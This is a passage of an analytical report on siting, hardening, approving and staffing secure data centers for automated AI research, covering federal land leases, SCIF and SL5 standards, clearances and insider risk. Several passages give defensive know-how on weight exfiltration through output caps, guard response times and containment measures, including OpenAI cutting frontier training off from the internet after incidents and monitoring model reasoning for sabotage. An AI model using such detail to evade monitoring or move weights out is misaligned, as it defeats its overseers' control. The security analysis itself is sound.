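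Savannah River has moved more slowly. In September 2025, NNSA offered ten tracts totaling 3,103 acres and asked for proposals by December 5, a deadline later extended to January 9 (NNSA, 2025). In July 2026, it announced that it had selected Amentum, an engineering contractor, to negotiate a lease in phases. NNSA gave no opening date and cautioned that the selection is not a final lease award.

Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, has no data center developer. Companies submitted proposals for two tracts by the December 2025 deadline, but the Department of Energy is turning them down for now so that it can complete the leases at Portsmouth and Paducah (Pounds, *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*). It hasn't ruled out data centers at Oak Ridge later.

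Idaho National Laboratory offered the most land, about 44,000 acres, and said it would favor projects with new types of energy, such as advanced reactors (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects*). The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) gave December 19, 2025, as the expected decision date. The department does not appear to have announced a developer since.

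In a separate program, the Army conditionally selected two companies in March 2026 to build data centers on its land, the investment firm Carlyle on about 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss, Texas, and the data center company CyrusOne on about 1,201 acres at Dugway Proving Ground, Utah, according to the U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026). Each company would hold a 50-year lease and pay for its own construction. CRE Daily's *Data Center Development Accelerates on Army Bases* puts the cost at $2 billion per site. At New Carlisle's cost of about $35 billion per gigawatt, including chips, $2 billion would pay for about 57 MW, though the $2 billion estimate may cover only the buildings.

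| Site | Developer | Planned size | Expected date | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, Ohio | SB Energy | 10 GW | First 800 MW in 2028, the rest by 2032 | Land cleared; early permits are for private land |
| Paducah, Kentucky | Brookfield | 1.8 GW | Complete in 2031 | Developer selected; power contract needs state approval |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | Amentum | 1 GW | Not published | Lease talks since July 2026 |
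| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | None | None | None | Proposals turned down for now |
| Idaho National Laboratory | None announced | 44,000 acres offered | None | Applications closed in November 2025 |
| Fort Bliss, Texas | Carlyle | 1,384 acres | Not published | Exclusive talks since March 2026 |
| Dugway, Utah | CyrusOne | 1,201 acres | Not published | Exclusive talks since March 2026 |

### Commercial campuses on government land

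At these sites, a company pays for the campus, owns it, and either uses it or rents it to customers. Officials still often describe the projects in terms of national security. When the Energy Department invited proposals for Oak Ridge, it was offering a lease for a private data center, but one official said the site would play a role in "Manhattan Project 2.0".

Savannah River is the most likely place for an exception. It made plutonium for nuclear weapons, and NNSA still has a field office there (World Nuclear News, *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project*, 2026). Amentum, the company selected for the AI project, has worked for the government for decades. But in the synopsis of its solicitation, *Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure and Energy Generation on DOE Land* (2025), the Department of Energy asks for a company to finance, own and operate an AI data center and its power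 supply, and mentions no classified use. NNSA's announcement of Amentum's selection doesn't mention any either. The announcement makes the lease subject to "safety and security evaluations", but these could be meant to protect the nuclear site from the data center.

The Portsmouth announcement comes a little closer. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026) says the data center "could have dedicated support of advanced research", including research on national security, but doesn't commit anyone to building for that use. SB Energy would own and operate the buildings, so the company's Japanese ownership would probably have to be addressed before any classified contract.

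The department's plan for Paducah describes a campus for AI and high-performance computing, with no mention of secret work. In Idaho, applicants could discuss supplying computing to the government, but they did not have to. The government has its strongest claim on capacity at the two Army bases, where the Army would keep the right to use part of each facility. The Army calls both projects commercial, and its share could run ordinary unclassified software.

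The sites might still host classified work. NNSA and the Army had not signed final leases when they announced their choices, so they could still add terms allowing it, and they might not publish them. At Portsmouth, OpenAI is both the main tenant and a developer whose research might need protection. It could ask SB Energy for a hardened building before anyone pours the foundations. The protection would then come from OpenAI's agreement with its landlord and the government, and it would matter little whether the building stood on federal land.

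### Speed compared with private campuses

The planned federal campuses are large by today's standards. Even the smallest, Savannah River, would be close in size to the biggest data centers now running, and Portsmouth would be about eight times as large as New Carlisle, after allowing for cooling. But private developers have moved much faster. The developer of Colossus 2, in Memphis, bought the main site in March 2025, and 18 months later the data center had nearly a gigawatt of IT power. The government took about 15 months to go from listing 16 sites to choosing a company to negotiate with at Savannah River.

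Private developers can pick the sites where power is available soonest, which explains part of the difference. Colossus 2 got much of its early electricity from gas turbines set up nearby, in Mississippi. A developer that starts today faces a shortage of turbines, even on private land. Kentucky Power wants permission for a gas plant that would serve a private campus in the east of the state and start running by 2031 (Tate, *Kentucky Power to ask state regulator to approve new gas plant*, 2026), the same year that Brookfield's campus at Paducah is due to be finished.

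Even a buyer as large as SoftBank has had trouble with power equipment. The Energy Department said in March that the Portsmouth project had secured its long-lead items, including high-voltage gear. In November SoftBank took a $3.7 billion charge to step back from reservations for power equipment, according to Cape Fear Advisors. It is unclear whether any of that equipment was meant for Ohio, and SB Energy says its turbine reservations fit its schedule. A priority order might still get a secured facility its turbines at the expense of a power plant that serves the same developer.

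Local opposition can cause delays that a federal order doesn't address. Both counties around Oak Ridge have adopted two-year moratoriums on data centers, although these don't apply inside the city. Along the Savannah River, residents worry about water. Van Brimmer (2026) reports in *Savannah River draws water-thirsty AI data centers on GA-SC border* that companies plan 12 data center projects in the river's basin, and that the six largest would together need about as much energy as New York City. The power plants that supply them would draw water from the river. At Portsmouth, OpenAI has promised to recirculate its cooling water, and OpenAI and SB Energy have each pledged $40 million to local communities.

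Kentucky's governor complained that he had not been kept informed about the Paducah project (James, *Republicans are applauding a massive Kentucky data center project*, 2026). He doesn't decide on the power contract himself, but a project that needs a state regulator's approval would be safer with the state government's support.

### Dividing the load among several sites

An automated research fleet does not need all its power in one place. A large training run is harder to split between sites because its chips must combine their results into one update of the weights every few seconds. For a model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each, an update is about 2 terabytes. A link of one terabit per second, which is very fast between cities, would take 16 seconds to send it once. Developers can compress the updates and send them while other work continues, and Google has trained Gemini models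 across several data centers, but training this way takes expensive links and careful engineering.

Running agents requires far less communication because each site keeps its own copy of the weights and each agent works on a separate task. If 260,000 agents (the middle case at a tenth of the benchmark rate) each write 30 tokens a second at four bytes per token, their combined output is about 31 megabytes a second. The same terabit link could carry 4,000 times as much. Most of that text would not need to leave the site, and the developer could deliver new weights on drives, as OpenAI did at Los Alamos.

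Reinforcement learning is harder to divide among sites. The model's many attempts at each task can run anywhere, but its weights keep changing, so every site would need frequent new copies of them. A secured facility's cap on outgoing data would slow the transfer of each copy.

Dean's shares give a rough idea of how much of a developer's research could move. They leave 35% to 40% of a company's computing for training runs and customers, after subtracting agents, their experiments, and the 20% for generating training data. If customers used none of that remainder, a 1 GW research program would need at most 400 MW at its main training site, or 600 MW if it also had to generate all its training data there. The other 400 to 600 MW could go to four to six sites the size of the middle case, provided each experiment fits at one site. The shares are speculative, but they suggest the largest site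 could be about half the size of the high case.

Splitting the computing between a main site and smaller ones makes the power much easier to find. The main site would need 480 to 840 MW, and Portsmouth's first phase falls within that range. Each smaller site would need 120 to 140 MW, which a utility is more likely to have available without building a new power plant. The developer could also open the sites one at a time, so that a late turbine or a lost permit would delay only some of them.

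A research fleet can also be a convenient customer for a utility. SB Energy has agreed that the Portsmouth campus will cut its electricity use or supply backup power during grid emergencies. A company serving paying users would lose sales if it cut its use, but a developer could pause some of its research agents for an afternoon or send their tasks to another secured site. However, every extra site holds another copy of the weights to protect.

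## Building and approving a large data center to classified standards

So far, the campuses on federal land are ordinary commercial projects, which usually lack the features needed to protect a copy of the weights. US intelligence agencies have detailed construction rules for secret facilities, known as ICD 705, but these suit offices better than server halls. A hall that draws hundreds of megawatts could probably still meet them if its designers plan for them early enough. But nobody has finished a standard for secure AI data centers, and the drafts restrict network links and software changes that a research fleet relies on every day.

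### What ICD 705 and TEMPEST require

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), better known as ICD 705, allows agencies to handle their most closely held secrets only in these facilities (SCIFs), which an official must approve beforehand. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2020) gives the construction details.

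The walls of a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF) run from the true floor to the true ceiling, past any raised flooring or hanging ceiling tiles, and the floor and ceiling must be as strong and soundproof as the walls. A standard wall has three layers of gypsum board on studs, with sound-deadening fill between them. Designers should avoid windows, and any that remain must not open. Builders put steel bars or grilles across most air ducts with openings larger than 96 square inches, about the size of a sheet of letter paper.

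Alarms cover the perimeter, and guards must respond within a time limit that depends on how the occupants store classified material. The limit is 15 minutes if they lock everything in approved safes when they leave. If they leave material out in the room, the limit is five minutes, or 15 if the site has an outer layer of security such as a fence with controlled gates.

TEMPEST standards deal with signals that can reveal the data electronic equipment is processing. The equipment gives off these signals as faint radio waves, and they can also leave a building along power cables and metal pipes. Builders block them with metal shielding, filters on the power lines and non-conducting sections in the pipes. A government specialist reviews the plans for each SCIF and recommends which of these measures it needs.

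The risk that someone could pick up a data center's radio emissions depends partly on how much land the owner controls around the building, since radio signals weaken with distance. In open air, moving the nearest listener from 10 meters to 1 kilometer away cuts the received power by a factor of 10,000. The large tracts at the Energy Department's sites are therefore an advantage, although distance helps much less with signals that travel along a cable.

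Commercial operators have had little reason to take these precautions. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) found that current data center standards, except those for classified sites, rarely include adequate controls on emitted signals.

### The same rules at 100 megawatts

The middle case, 100 MW, has about 45,000 GB300s in 625 racks of 72. If each rack takes up five square meters, including its share of the aisles, the racks cover about 3,100 square meters, less than half a soccer field. Storage and ordinary servers add to that, but the transformers, generators and chillers, which take up much of a data center's site, can stand outside the secure perimeter. Building the walls and shielding is therefore manageable, but dealing with the power, cooling water and people that have to cross them is more difficult.

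The specification recommends that electricity enter a SCIF at a single point, which makes the cables easier to inspect and filter, but data center operators usually want at least two separate supplies so that one fault does not stop the machines. At 415 volts, a common voltage inside data centers, a 100 MW hall would draw about 139,000 amps of three-phase current. A filter rated for 400 amps could handle about 290 kilowatts, so the hall would need about 350 of them. Filtering at a higher voltage would take fewer filters, but the transformers and the people who maintain them would then have to be inside the perimeter.

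Almost all of the power turns into heat. Liquid cooling, which the newest AI racks use anyway, makes a shielded hall far more practical than air cooling would. If the cooling water warms by 10°C, pumps have to move about 2.4 cubic meters of it every second. Five pipes 60 centimeters across could carry that flow in each direction, few enough that builders can fit each one with non-conducting sections. A hall cooled by outside air that also warmed by 10°C would need about 1,700 square meters of duct openings, all behind grilles and shielding.

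If one accelerator in 20 needs hands-on work each year, technicians will make about six repairs a day in the middle case and 62 in the high case. Someone has to inspect each replacement part before it is installed. The owner may also have to destroy failed parts that could hold cryptographic keys or data, instead of returning them to the manufacturer.

Running servers can't be kept in a safe, so the hall would presumably fall under the five-minute rule for guard response, or the 15-minute rule on a fenced campus. Fifteen minutes could be long enough for armed intruders to carry out a few drives. Encryption should make the drives useless without their keys, but operators who expect the SL5 attacker would want guards much closer.

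### The draft standard for SL5

Thiergart and colleagues adapt ICD 705 to AI by dividing a site into Red Zones and Black Zones. Every machine on the closed network, and every room where people use that network, must be in a Red Zone. Red Zones have the continuous walls of a SCIF, plus shielding and filtered power. A Black Zone can be in the same building but has no network path to protected information, so ordinary technicians could maintain the chillers and generators there. The draft does not specify how to isolate shared power, cooling and fire suppression, through which an outsider might shut down the machines or study their power use.

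| | ICD 705 specification | SL5 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Windows | As few as possible | None unless safety codes require them |
| Radio shielding | Where a TEMPEST specialist recommends it | Every Red Zone, plus shielded racks for machines that hold weights |
| Main entrance | A vestibule where practical | Interlocking doors at every entry point |
| Unescorted entry | People with government clearances | People in the company's highest vetting tier, always in pairs |
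| Approval | An intelligence agency | The company's own security chief |

The shielded racks follow NSA 94-106, a National Security Agency specification for metal enclosures that block radio signals. In the high case, up to 6,250 racks could need shielded enclosures, each with its own door, power filters and pipe connections. A rack loses its shielding whenever a technician opens the door, which is a good reason to shield the room as well.

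The number is much lower if only some of the machines hold the weights. In the middle case, the agents use 12 to 22 MW, or about 75 to 140 racks. Of the experiments, only those on the strongest model would add to that. Storage for checkpoints also counts. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that a checkpoint, which lets a training run resume after a failure, is also a portable copy of the model.

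Thiergart and colleagues have not decided whether the racks must meet the full NSA specification, or whether an enclave needs its own racks, its own room or its own building. A builder would want to know both before construction starts. The rules on shielding are hard to follow even for ordinary SCIFs. *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design*, published in *In Compliance Magazine*, describes growing confusion in the industry over what ICD 705 and NSA 94-106 each require.

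Only approved and signed code may run inside a weight enclave, so nobody may write and test code there interactively. This would hinder researchers who study a model's internal workings, since they normally work by trial and error. Outside the enclave, the agents' own experiments may use unreviewed code in confined environments.

The draft also suggests ways to keep the cap on outgoing data low. The enclave could strip out the model's reasoning and release only its answers, or release only high-level plans for weaker models outside to carry out. If nine-tenths of the text from 100,000 instances is reasoning that stays inside, stealing a one-terabyte model through the channel would take almost six days instead of 14 hours. But anyone who wants to monitor the model's reasoning for signs of sabotage would then have to do it inside the enclave, with approved software.

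### One facility for each enclave

Each weight enclave must fit inside a single facility, so a developer that spreads its fleet over several sites needs several enclaves. No network may connect them directly, and any transfer over the cap must go on encrypted drives. This is a minor burden when the developer is running agents, because they need new weights only when the model changes.

Training is harder to split between sites. A run that combines its chips' results every ten seconds does so about 780,000 times in 90 days. If couriers carried the results between sites once a day, it would do so 90 times. Thiergart and colleagues mention daily courier exchanges as a speculative option for reinforcement learning, but concede that training across sites may prove infeasible under their rule. They are also unsure whether anyone can secure a long-distance link against a state, even with two encryption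 devices from different suppliers in series.

The main training site would therefore have to be one enclave. It would need 480 to 840 MW, including cooling, so it might not fit in one of the buildings planned at Portsmouth, which would average about 590 MW. The draft does not define how far a "facility" extends, and a developer would presumably argue that neighboring buildings inside one fence count as a single facility.

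Splitting the agents among sites improves security because each enclave can have its own cap. At a tenth of the benchmark rate, the high case has 2.6 million agents. If each writes 30 tokens a second, together they would produce a terabyte of text in 53 minutes. Each of ten 100 MW enclaves would take about nine hours to produce that much. A thief who controlled all ten could still take a different tenth of the weights from each in 53 minutes, but would have to break into ten sites.

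The machines that run the agents' code should also be close to the enclave, because enclave traffic that leaves a Red Zone has to run through hardened conduit with alarms, even if it is encrypted. Such conduit is practical between neighboring buildings but hardly between states.

### RAND's inference data center

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a more radical approach, which is to build a facility only to run trained models at SL5 and leave out every feature that this purpose does not need. The design divides the system into partitions so that a break-in at one does not expose the rest. The partitions are connected by data diodes, which are links that physically carry data in only one direction, for instance an optical fiber with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other.

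Engineers would also apply formal methods to the most critical parts, including the rules for passing data between partitions. This means proving mathematically that a component meets its specification for every possible input, whereas ordinary testing covers only the inputs that engineers try. Proofs are easier for small, simple components, which is one reason to strip the design down.

RAND concludes that a large data center can be built to classified standards today with proven technologies. It also recommends starting detailed design and prototypes, so its conclusion applies to the components rather than to a complete, working center. It lists limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access as constraints, and recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for general use.

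The constraints could be strict. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, a set of slides by a RAND researcher and a consultant (Comer and Young, 2026), works through the design of an AI data center that could withstand a state attacker. Their design is available only intermittently, tolerates delay, runs fixed software, has no networking, restricts deliveries and keeps minimal staff on site. They think adding security controls to a general-purpose data center has "limited upside".

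Delay would be the biggest obstacle for research agents. An agent writes some code, runs it, reads the result and decides what to try next. One diode could carry its code out to other machines and a second could bring the results back. If a task needs 200 such exchanges, the agent would wait about three minutes in total if each took one second, but at least 33 hours if operators collected and delivered the data every ten minutes. The outgoing diode would also need a cap like the one in the SL5 draft, because a diode stops commands from coming in through that link but does not stop weights from leaving.

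Restricted access to the machines seems easier to tolerate. If technicians visited every three months, one chip in 20 failed each year, and each failure idled a four-chip server, about 5% of the fleet would be down just before a visit, and about 2.5% on average.

The software could stay fixed for weeks at a time but not for years, because a new model often needs new code to run efficiently. Engineers would have to check that code and redo any proofs it affects before the agents could use the model. A center that only runs trained models also cannot train new ones or test changes to model weights, so reinforcement learning and many experiments would need another, equally secure facility.

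On this evidence, the design could support research agents if the diodes ran continuously and the developer kept a second secure area for experiments. It would suit the low case better than the high one. With the delays Comer and Young accept, it would suit long analyses and other work that needs few exchanges, but not ordinary AI research.

OpenAI has already taken a step toward isolation, though its purpose was to contain the model. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reports that OpenAI decided in October, after a series of incidents, to stop giving frontier models internet access during training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes training without live internet access and a system that can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. A leading private developer can evidently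 keep training under this restriction, but cutting a training job off from the internet is a much smaller step than removing every outside connection from the building.

Hardening will also slow the models' output somewhat. OpenAI's safety monitoring alone requires 20% extra computing during development, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*.

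### Who approves the building

Before a company can apply for a SCIF, it needs a government sponsor, usually through a contract, to confirm that it has to handle classified information, as the builder Adamo Security explains in *An overview of what's required for the construction of a Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility*. A developer that only wants to protect its own unclassified research might not find a sponsor.

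The head of an intelligence agency can approve a SCIF or delegate that authority to an accrediting official. That official reviews the design concept, the plan for securing the construction site, and the final design before building starts. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center advises owners to coordinate their security plans with the official before they draw up construction plans, order materials or sign contracts. American companies should do the work, preferably with US citizens. When the building is finished, the official decides whether to accredit it. The computer systems inside need a separate authorization.

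ODNI set no deadline for accreditation, and there is no public record of how long it takes for a hall of 100 MW or more. The nearest example is Venado, a 2 MW machine that Los Alamos moved to a classified network about a year after installing it. That year included scientific work as well as approval, and the laboratory already handled nuclear secrets. A developer could shorten the wait by seeking approval for one hall at a time, so that the first could operate while builders finish the others.

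An agency head can also waive parts of the rules for a documented mission need, but the person who grants the waiver may not also be the accrediting official. Other agencies do not have to accept a SCIF that needed a waiver. In a race against another country, a waiver might save months of construction, but the facility would still have the security weakness that the waiver allowed.

Self-approval under the SL5 draft avoids the wait for an agency's approval, but the approver's employer loses money every day the chips are idle. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether such self-certification provides meaningful assurance.

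The government has not yet written its own standard for these buildings. The AI Action Plan called for one, but the National Institute of Standards and Technology is still doing the preliminary work. In July, the institute published a draft of Guo and Tomlinson's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), which examines threats and security gaps and makes basic recommendations as a foundation for later guidelines. The analysis covers only the computing environment and leaves the site perimeter, the building, the power and cooling controls, the supply chain and the staff to a related project. Designers who want to start construction in 2027 will probably have to rely on ICD 705, the SL5 draft and their own judgment.

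### Converting a finished site

The SCIF rules allow some reuse of existing buildings. A brick or concrete wall can stay if it is as strong as a new wall must be, and the accrediting official can accept other methods that protect equally well. A developer might therefore put a shielded room inside an existing hall and leave the power plant and chillers where they are.

The owner would have to empty the hall first, reroute any pipes and cables that serve other parts of the building, and make space for the filters. In the middle case, the chips would lose about $120 million in value for every three months they sat idle.

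The owner also cannot be sure what the original builders left in the walls. When an agency expands a SCIF abroad into space that it has not controlled at the Secret level, the specification requires "maximum demolition" of that space. The rule does not apply inside the United States, but an attacker with years to prepare could have planted devices in an American data center too. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* reports Harris and Harris's finding that existing data centers cannot keep states from stealing model weights.

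Known projects have mostly moved commercial technology into secure buildings instead of upgrading commercial buildings. OpenAI's model went to Los Alamos, and the plan Constantin describes would put CoreWeave's cloud in data centers already accredited as SCIFs. This approach works for a few thousand accelerators, but few accredited buildings are likely to have 100 MW of spare power.

Thiergart and colleagues want developers to be able to switch on SL5 within six months of deciding to. But they warn that facility construction and hardware "cannot be retrofitted on short notice", so six months is feasible only at a site prepared years earlier. The most sensible compromise seems to be a new commercial building with some halls that have suitable walls, separate utilities and room for filters and shielding. The developer could use these halls for ordinary work until it needs the protection. This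 would cost far less than rebuilding a full data center later.

How much preparation is needed depends on what the developer wants to protect. Securing offices and experiment halls matters less if the only concern is the model weights. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues warn in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that protecting research insights from highly capable states could require isolated facilities and restrictions on travel and communication, and that some measures might take years to prepare.

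### Foreign owners

A company that wants classified work must also disclose any foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). Officials consider whether a foreign owner, lender or board member could use that position to gain access to classified information or disrupt the work. If so, the company must mitigate the risk before it can get a facility clearance.

The remedy depends on how much power the foreign party has. A board resolution may be enough if the foreign party is a small shareholder with no right to a board seat. A foreign parent may have to accept a security agreement that limits its role, or hand its voting rights to cleared American citizens who run the company without it. Giving up control is a serious demand to make of a parent that has invested billions of dollars.

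At Portsmouth, officials would have to consider that SB Energy's parent, SoftBank, is Japanese. Mitchell (2026) reports in *NVIDIA backs Ohio AI campus for OpenAI at PORTS-Pike* that NVIDIA has partnered with SB Energy to secure land, power and shell capacity (buildings without their computers) for an initial 4.25 GW, with OpenAI as the tenant. If American companies own the computers and run the Red Zones, SB Energy could remain a landlord with no access to the weights, which may ease that concern. SB Energy would still control equipment that could cut off the power, so officials would probably want American staff in charge of that equipment too. SoftBank is also a large shareholder in OpenAI, which would have to disclose that stake in its own application.

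Brookfield, the developer at Paducah, has a Canadian parent. This foreign ownership should be easier to offset, because US law counts Canada as part of the American defense industrial base. But Brookfield also manages money for investors from many other countries, and officials would want to know whether any of them had influence over the campus.

These rules apply only to classified work. If OpenAI hardened a building at Portsmouth without a classified contract, no official would have to review SoftBank's role, and OpenAI would have to decide for itself how much to trust its landlord.

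## Finding and clearing the staff

An automated research fleet still needs builders to put up the data center, operators to keep the machines running and researchers to direct the models. Builders are the largest group, at several thousand per gigawatt, but most never need a security clearance. Researchers will probably be the hardest to clear, because many of the best come from abroad and the government normally clears only US citizens.

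### Workers per gigawatt

The best public figures for builders and operators come from the Paducah campus in Kentucky, where the Department of Energy expects about 8,000 construction jobs and 600 permanent ones. That is about 4,400 builders and 330 operators per gigawatt of the campus's 1.8 GW. If the 1.8 GW includes cooling, both figures are 20% to 40% higher per gigawatt of IT power. The construction jobs may include work on the gas plants and batteries.

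A classified site needs more people than this. Staffing one guard post around the clock takes about five people, since a week has 168 hours and each person works about 35 of them after leave and training. Twenty posts would take about 100 guards. The high case has 62 repairs a day. If outside technicians spend two hours on each while two vetted employees watch, the site needs about 50 escorts. Perhaps another 50 people would run the alarm room, inspect parts, and manage visitors and vetting records. The total of 200 is a rough guess. If an armed assault were expected, the site would need several times as many guards.

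The number of researchers depends much less on power. Aschenbrenner imagines a core team of a few hundred, while a developer that moved its whole research staff might bring in a few thousand.

| Group | People for 1 GW | Who needs a clearance at a classified site |
|---|---|---|
| Builders | About 4,400 | Some of those who fit out the secure areas |
| Operators, including security staff | About 530 | Everyone who enters the secure areas without an escort |
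| Researchers | A few hundred to a few thousand | Everyone who works on the classified network |

Builders who work on foundations, outer walls and power plants generally don't need a clearance. Inside a SCIF, the construction site's security plan determines what checks they need. People who install alarms, power filters and accelerators are more likely to need clearances. Clearances also matter more if the developer opens one hall at a time, because crews would then work next to halls that already hold model weights.

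### Clearances and the backlog

A clearance is the government's decision that a person may have access to classified information. Secret information could cause serious damage to national security if it leaked, and Top Secret information could cause exceptionally grave damage. Sensitive compartmented information, which SCIFs are built to protect, is a designation that lets people with Top Secret clearances see particular compartments of information, rather than a level above Top Secret, as RAND explains in a guide to vetting.

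The Energy Department's Q clearance covers Top Secret information about nuclear weapons design and requires much the same investigation as a Top Secret clearance. Staff at a data center on the department's land would need a Q clearance only if they handled nuclear data or had to enter guarded parts of a weapons site.

An employer starts the process by making a conditional job offer and sponsoring the applicant, who fills in a long questionnaire. Investigators check the answers, and adjudicators decide whether the person is an acceptable risk. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which does most of the government's investigations, recently reported average times for company employees. ClearanceJobs, a recruiting site for cleared workers, gives the breakdown:

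| Clearance | Initiation | Investigation | Adjudication | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | 21 days | 59 days | 117 days | 197 days |
| Top Secret | 20 days | 97 days | 126 days | 243 days |

Older figures look better partly because DCSA used to report only the fastest 90% of cases. By that measure, Top Secret investigations took 60 days on average in spring 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*. If the fastest 90% averaged 60 days and all cases averaged 97, the slowest tenth averaged about 430 days. This is a rough estimate because the two figures cover somewhat different groups of applicants. AI researchers who have lived abroad or have foreign relatives seem likely to be in that slowest tenth.

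Figures from before 2025 are even less reliable. The congressional watchdog GAO found that the method agencies used to calculate times for 95% of clearances made much of the 2020 to 2024 data too low.

DCSA's backlog grew from 98,000 cases in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the spring quarter. The council attributes the growth to requests from the military and other agencies, and to alerts about people who already hold clearances. A gigawatt site would add only about 2,000 applications, or 1.3% of the backlog, if a tenth of the builders, all 530 operators, and 1,000 researchers needed clearances. The government could move that many to the front of the queue without much harm to anyone else.

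The developer could also hire people who already have clearances. DCSA takes up to two days to transfer a vetted worker's approval within the Defense Department. Its continuous monitoring program has about 984,000 enrollments from industry, so finding 530 guards, technicians and security officers should be possible. However, contractors compete hard for cleared workers, and few AI researchers are likely to be among them.

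Other shortcuts are less certain. About 80% of workers start their jobs on a preliminary decision, before vetting is complete, but the council bases this figure on reports from about half of agencies. Starting a job also doesn't mean having unsupervised access to a frontier model's weights. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes DCSA's attempts to have AI make small decisions and pass the results to a person. The averages above suggest that most applicants' checks are not yet finished in hours.

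### Researchers from abroad

No leading developer publishes its researchers' citizenship. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* collects the closest available data. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, found that roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. MacroPolo, which tracks AI talent, found that 38% of researchers who published at leading conferences had earned their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier.

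Both figures overstate the problem for clearances, since many immigrants become citizens and some Americans study abroad. Visa records understate it. Rahman (2026) reports in *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* that the government approved 219 people for H-1B work visas at Anthropic between fiscal years 2021 and 2026, but that count leaves out permanent residents and people on other visas. A large share of frontier researchers probably could not get a normal clearance, but nobody outside the companies can say how large that share is.

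The simplest response is to exclude foreign researchers. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department imposed a similar restriction on Anthropic by requiring a license before any foreign person could use its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic could not screen users by nationality, so it cut off everyone, including its own foreign employees, until the department lifted the order on June 30. A secured facility would at least know who its users were, but it would lose the excluded researchers' work, and some of them might take their knowledge to a rival company or country.

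Excluding foreign-born staff would not keep out every spy. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, and Theodore Hall, who was born in New York, both passed atomic secrets from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union. Los Alamos depended heavily on scientists who had fled Europe, so a ban on the foreign-born would have kept out some of the project's best people.

The government sometimes makes an exception to let a noncitizen with a rare skill see specific classified information, generally no higher than Secret. Companies can also employ noncitizens on unclassified work under export law. Showing controlled technology to a foreign employee in the United States counts as an export to that person's country, so the company may need a license for each such employee. Some existing exceptions cover citizens of partner countries, but Just Security found none for citizens of China. The government's policy is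 to deny licenses for sharing weapons-related technical data with Chinese citizens.

The developer could also have foreign researchers work outside the secure zone, on smaller models or on ideas that colleagues test inside. The SL5 draft would require their code and data to pass through a screening area before entering the closed network. This arrangement worked better when people wrote most of the code, because once agents do most of the research, a researcher who cannot read the strongest model's output can contribute much less.

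### Private vetting under the SL5 draft

A developer that keeps its research unclassified can set its own rules for vetting staff, within employment and export law. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues assigns every job one of five Sensitivity Levels, from ordinary corporate access at SenL-1 to custody of the model weights at SenL-5. Everyone fills in a "Private SF-86", modeled on the government's questionnaire, and the company checks it against sources it can lawfully use. At the top two levels, the company also interviews the employee and their references.

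Employees with more access face more restrictions. Those at SenL-3 report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs, those at SenL-4 give notice of travel, and those at SenL-5 accept restrictions that continue after they leave the company. The company rescreens employees every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

The scheme would let a company admit noncitizens, though Thiergart and colleagues haven't settled how to check records abroad to an equivalent standard. A company also cannot search secret intelligence files, so it could miss an applicant whom the government already suspects. Privacy laws in California and Illinois may limit how closely it can monitor staff. Just Security cites a California law that lets job candidates request a copy of certain background reports, which would show a spy what investigators had found.

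Government help could fill some of these gaps. The June 2026 presidential memorandum on frontier models lists vetting as one kind of help agencies may offer AI companies. The government could keep the sensitive evidence and give the developer only a recommendation. Nevo suggests exceptions to employment law for these jobs, citing the rules for nuclear plants as a precedent. The SL5 Task Force's *PS-3 Personnel Screening*, an update to the draft, describes a formal government partnership as the strongest option but says it may require new legal authority.

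*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) also recommends vetting designed for people with access to sensitive AI capabilities. The experts consulted for the paper did not score this vetting among their ten most important priorities, which suggests that attention has gone mainly to technical defenses.

The draft's access rules could create more work than the vetting. Only SenL-5 employees may enter Red Zones without an escort, and these zones include offices on the closed network. A developer with 1,000 researchers in those offices would have to put them all through its strictest vetting or escort them all day. At one escort for every five researchers, it would need 200 escorts on each shift, as many as all the extra security staff estimated above. This seems to conflict with Nevo's view that SL5 would affect only small groups. A later draft could resolve the conflict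 by requiring SenL-5 only in the weight enclaves and allowing a lower level in researchers' offices.

### Fewer people, each with more power

Automation should reduce the number of people who need access. Suppose one person in 1,000 would betray the project, and each acts independently. If 1,000 people have access, the chance that at least one would betray it is 63%. With 100 people, the chance falls to about 10%. This greatly reduces the risk of weight theft, which may require only one insider.

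Having a smaller staff helps much less against sabotage. If 100 people direct the fleet instead of 1,000, each directs ten times as much computing. On average, disloyal people still control a thousandth of the fleet, but incidents are rarer and much larger. In the high case, each of 100 researchers would direct about 10 MW, as much as the whole fleet in the low case.

A small staff also weakens the two-person rule. If a spy agency had recruited two employees and managers paired people at random each working day, the two would work together about once in four years in a staff of 1,000, but two or three times a year in a staff of 100. With a smaller staff, the agency would also have fewer people to study before deciding whom to approach.

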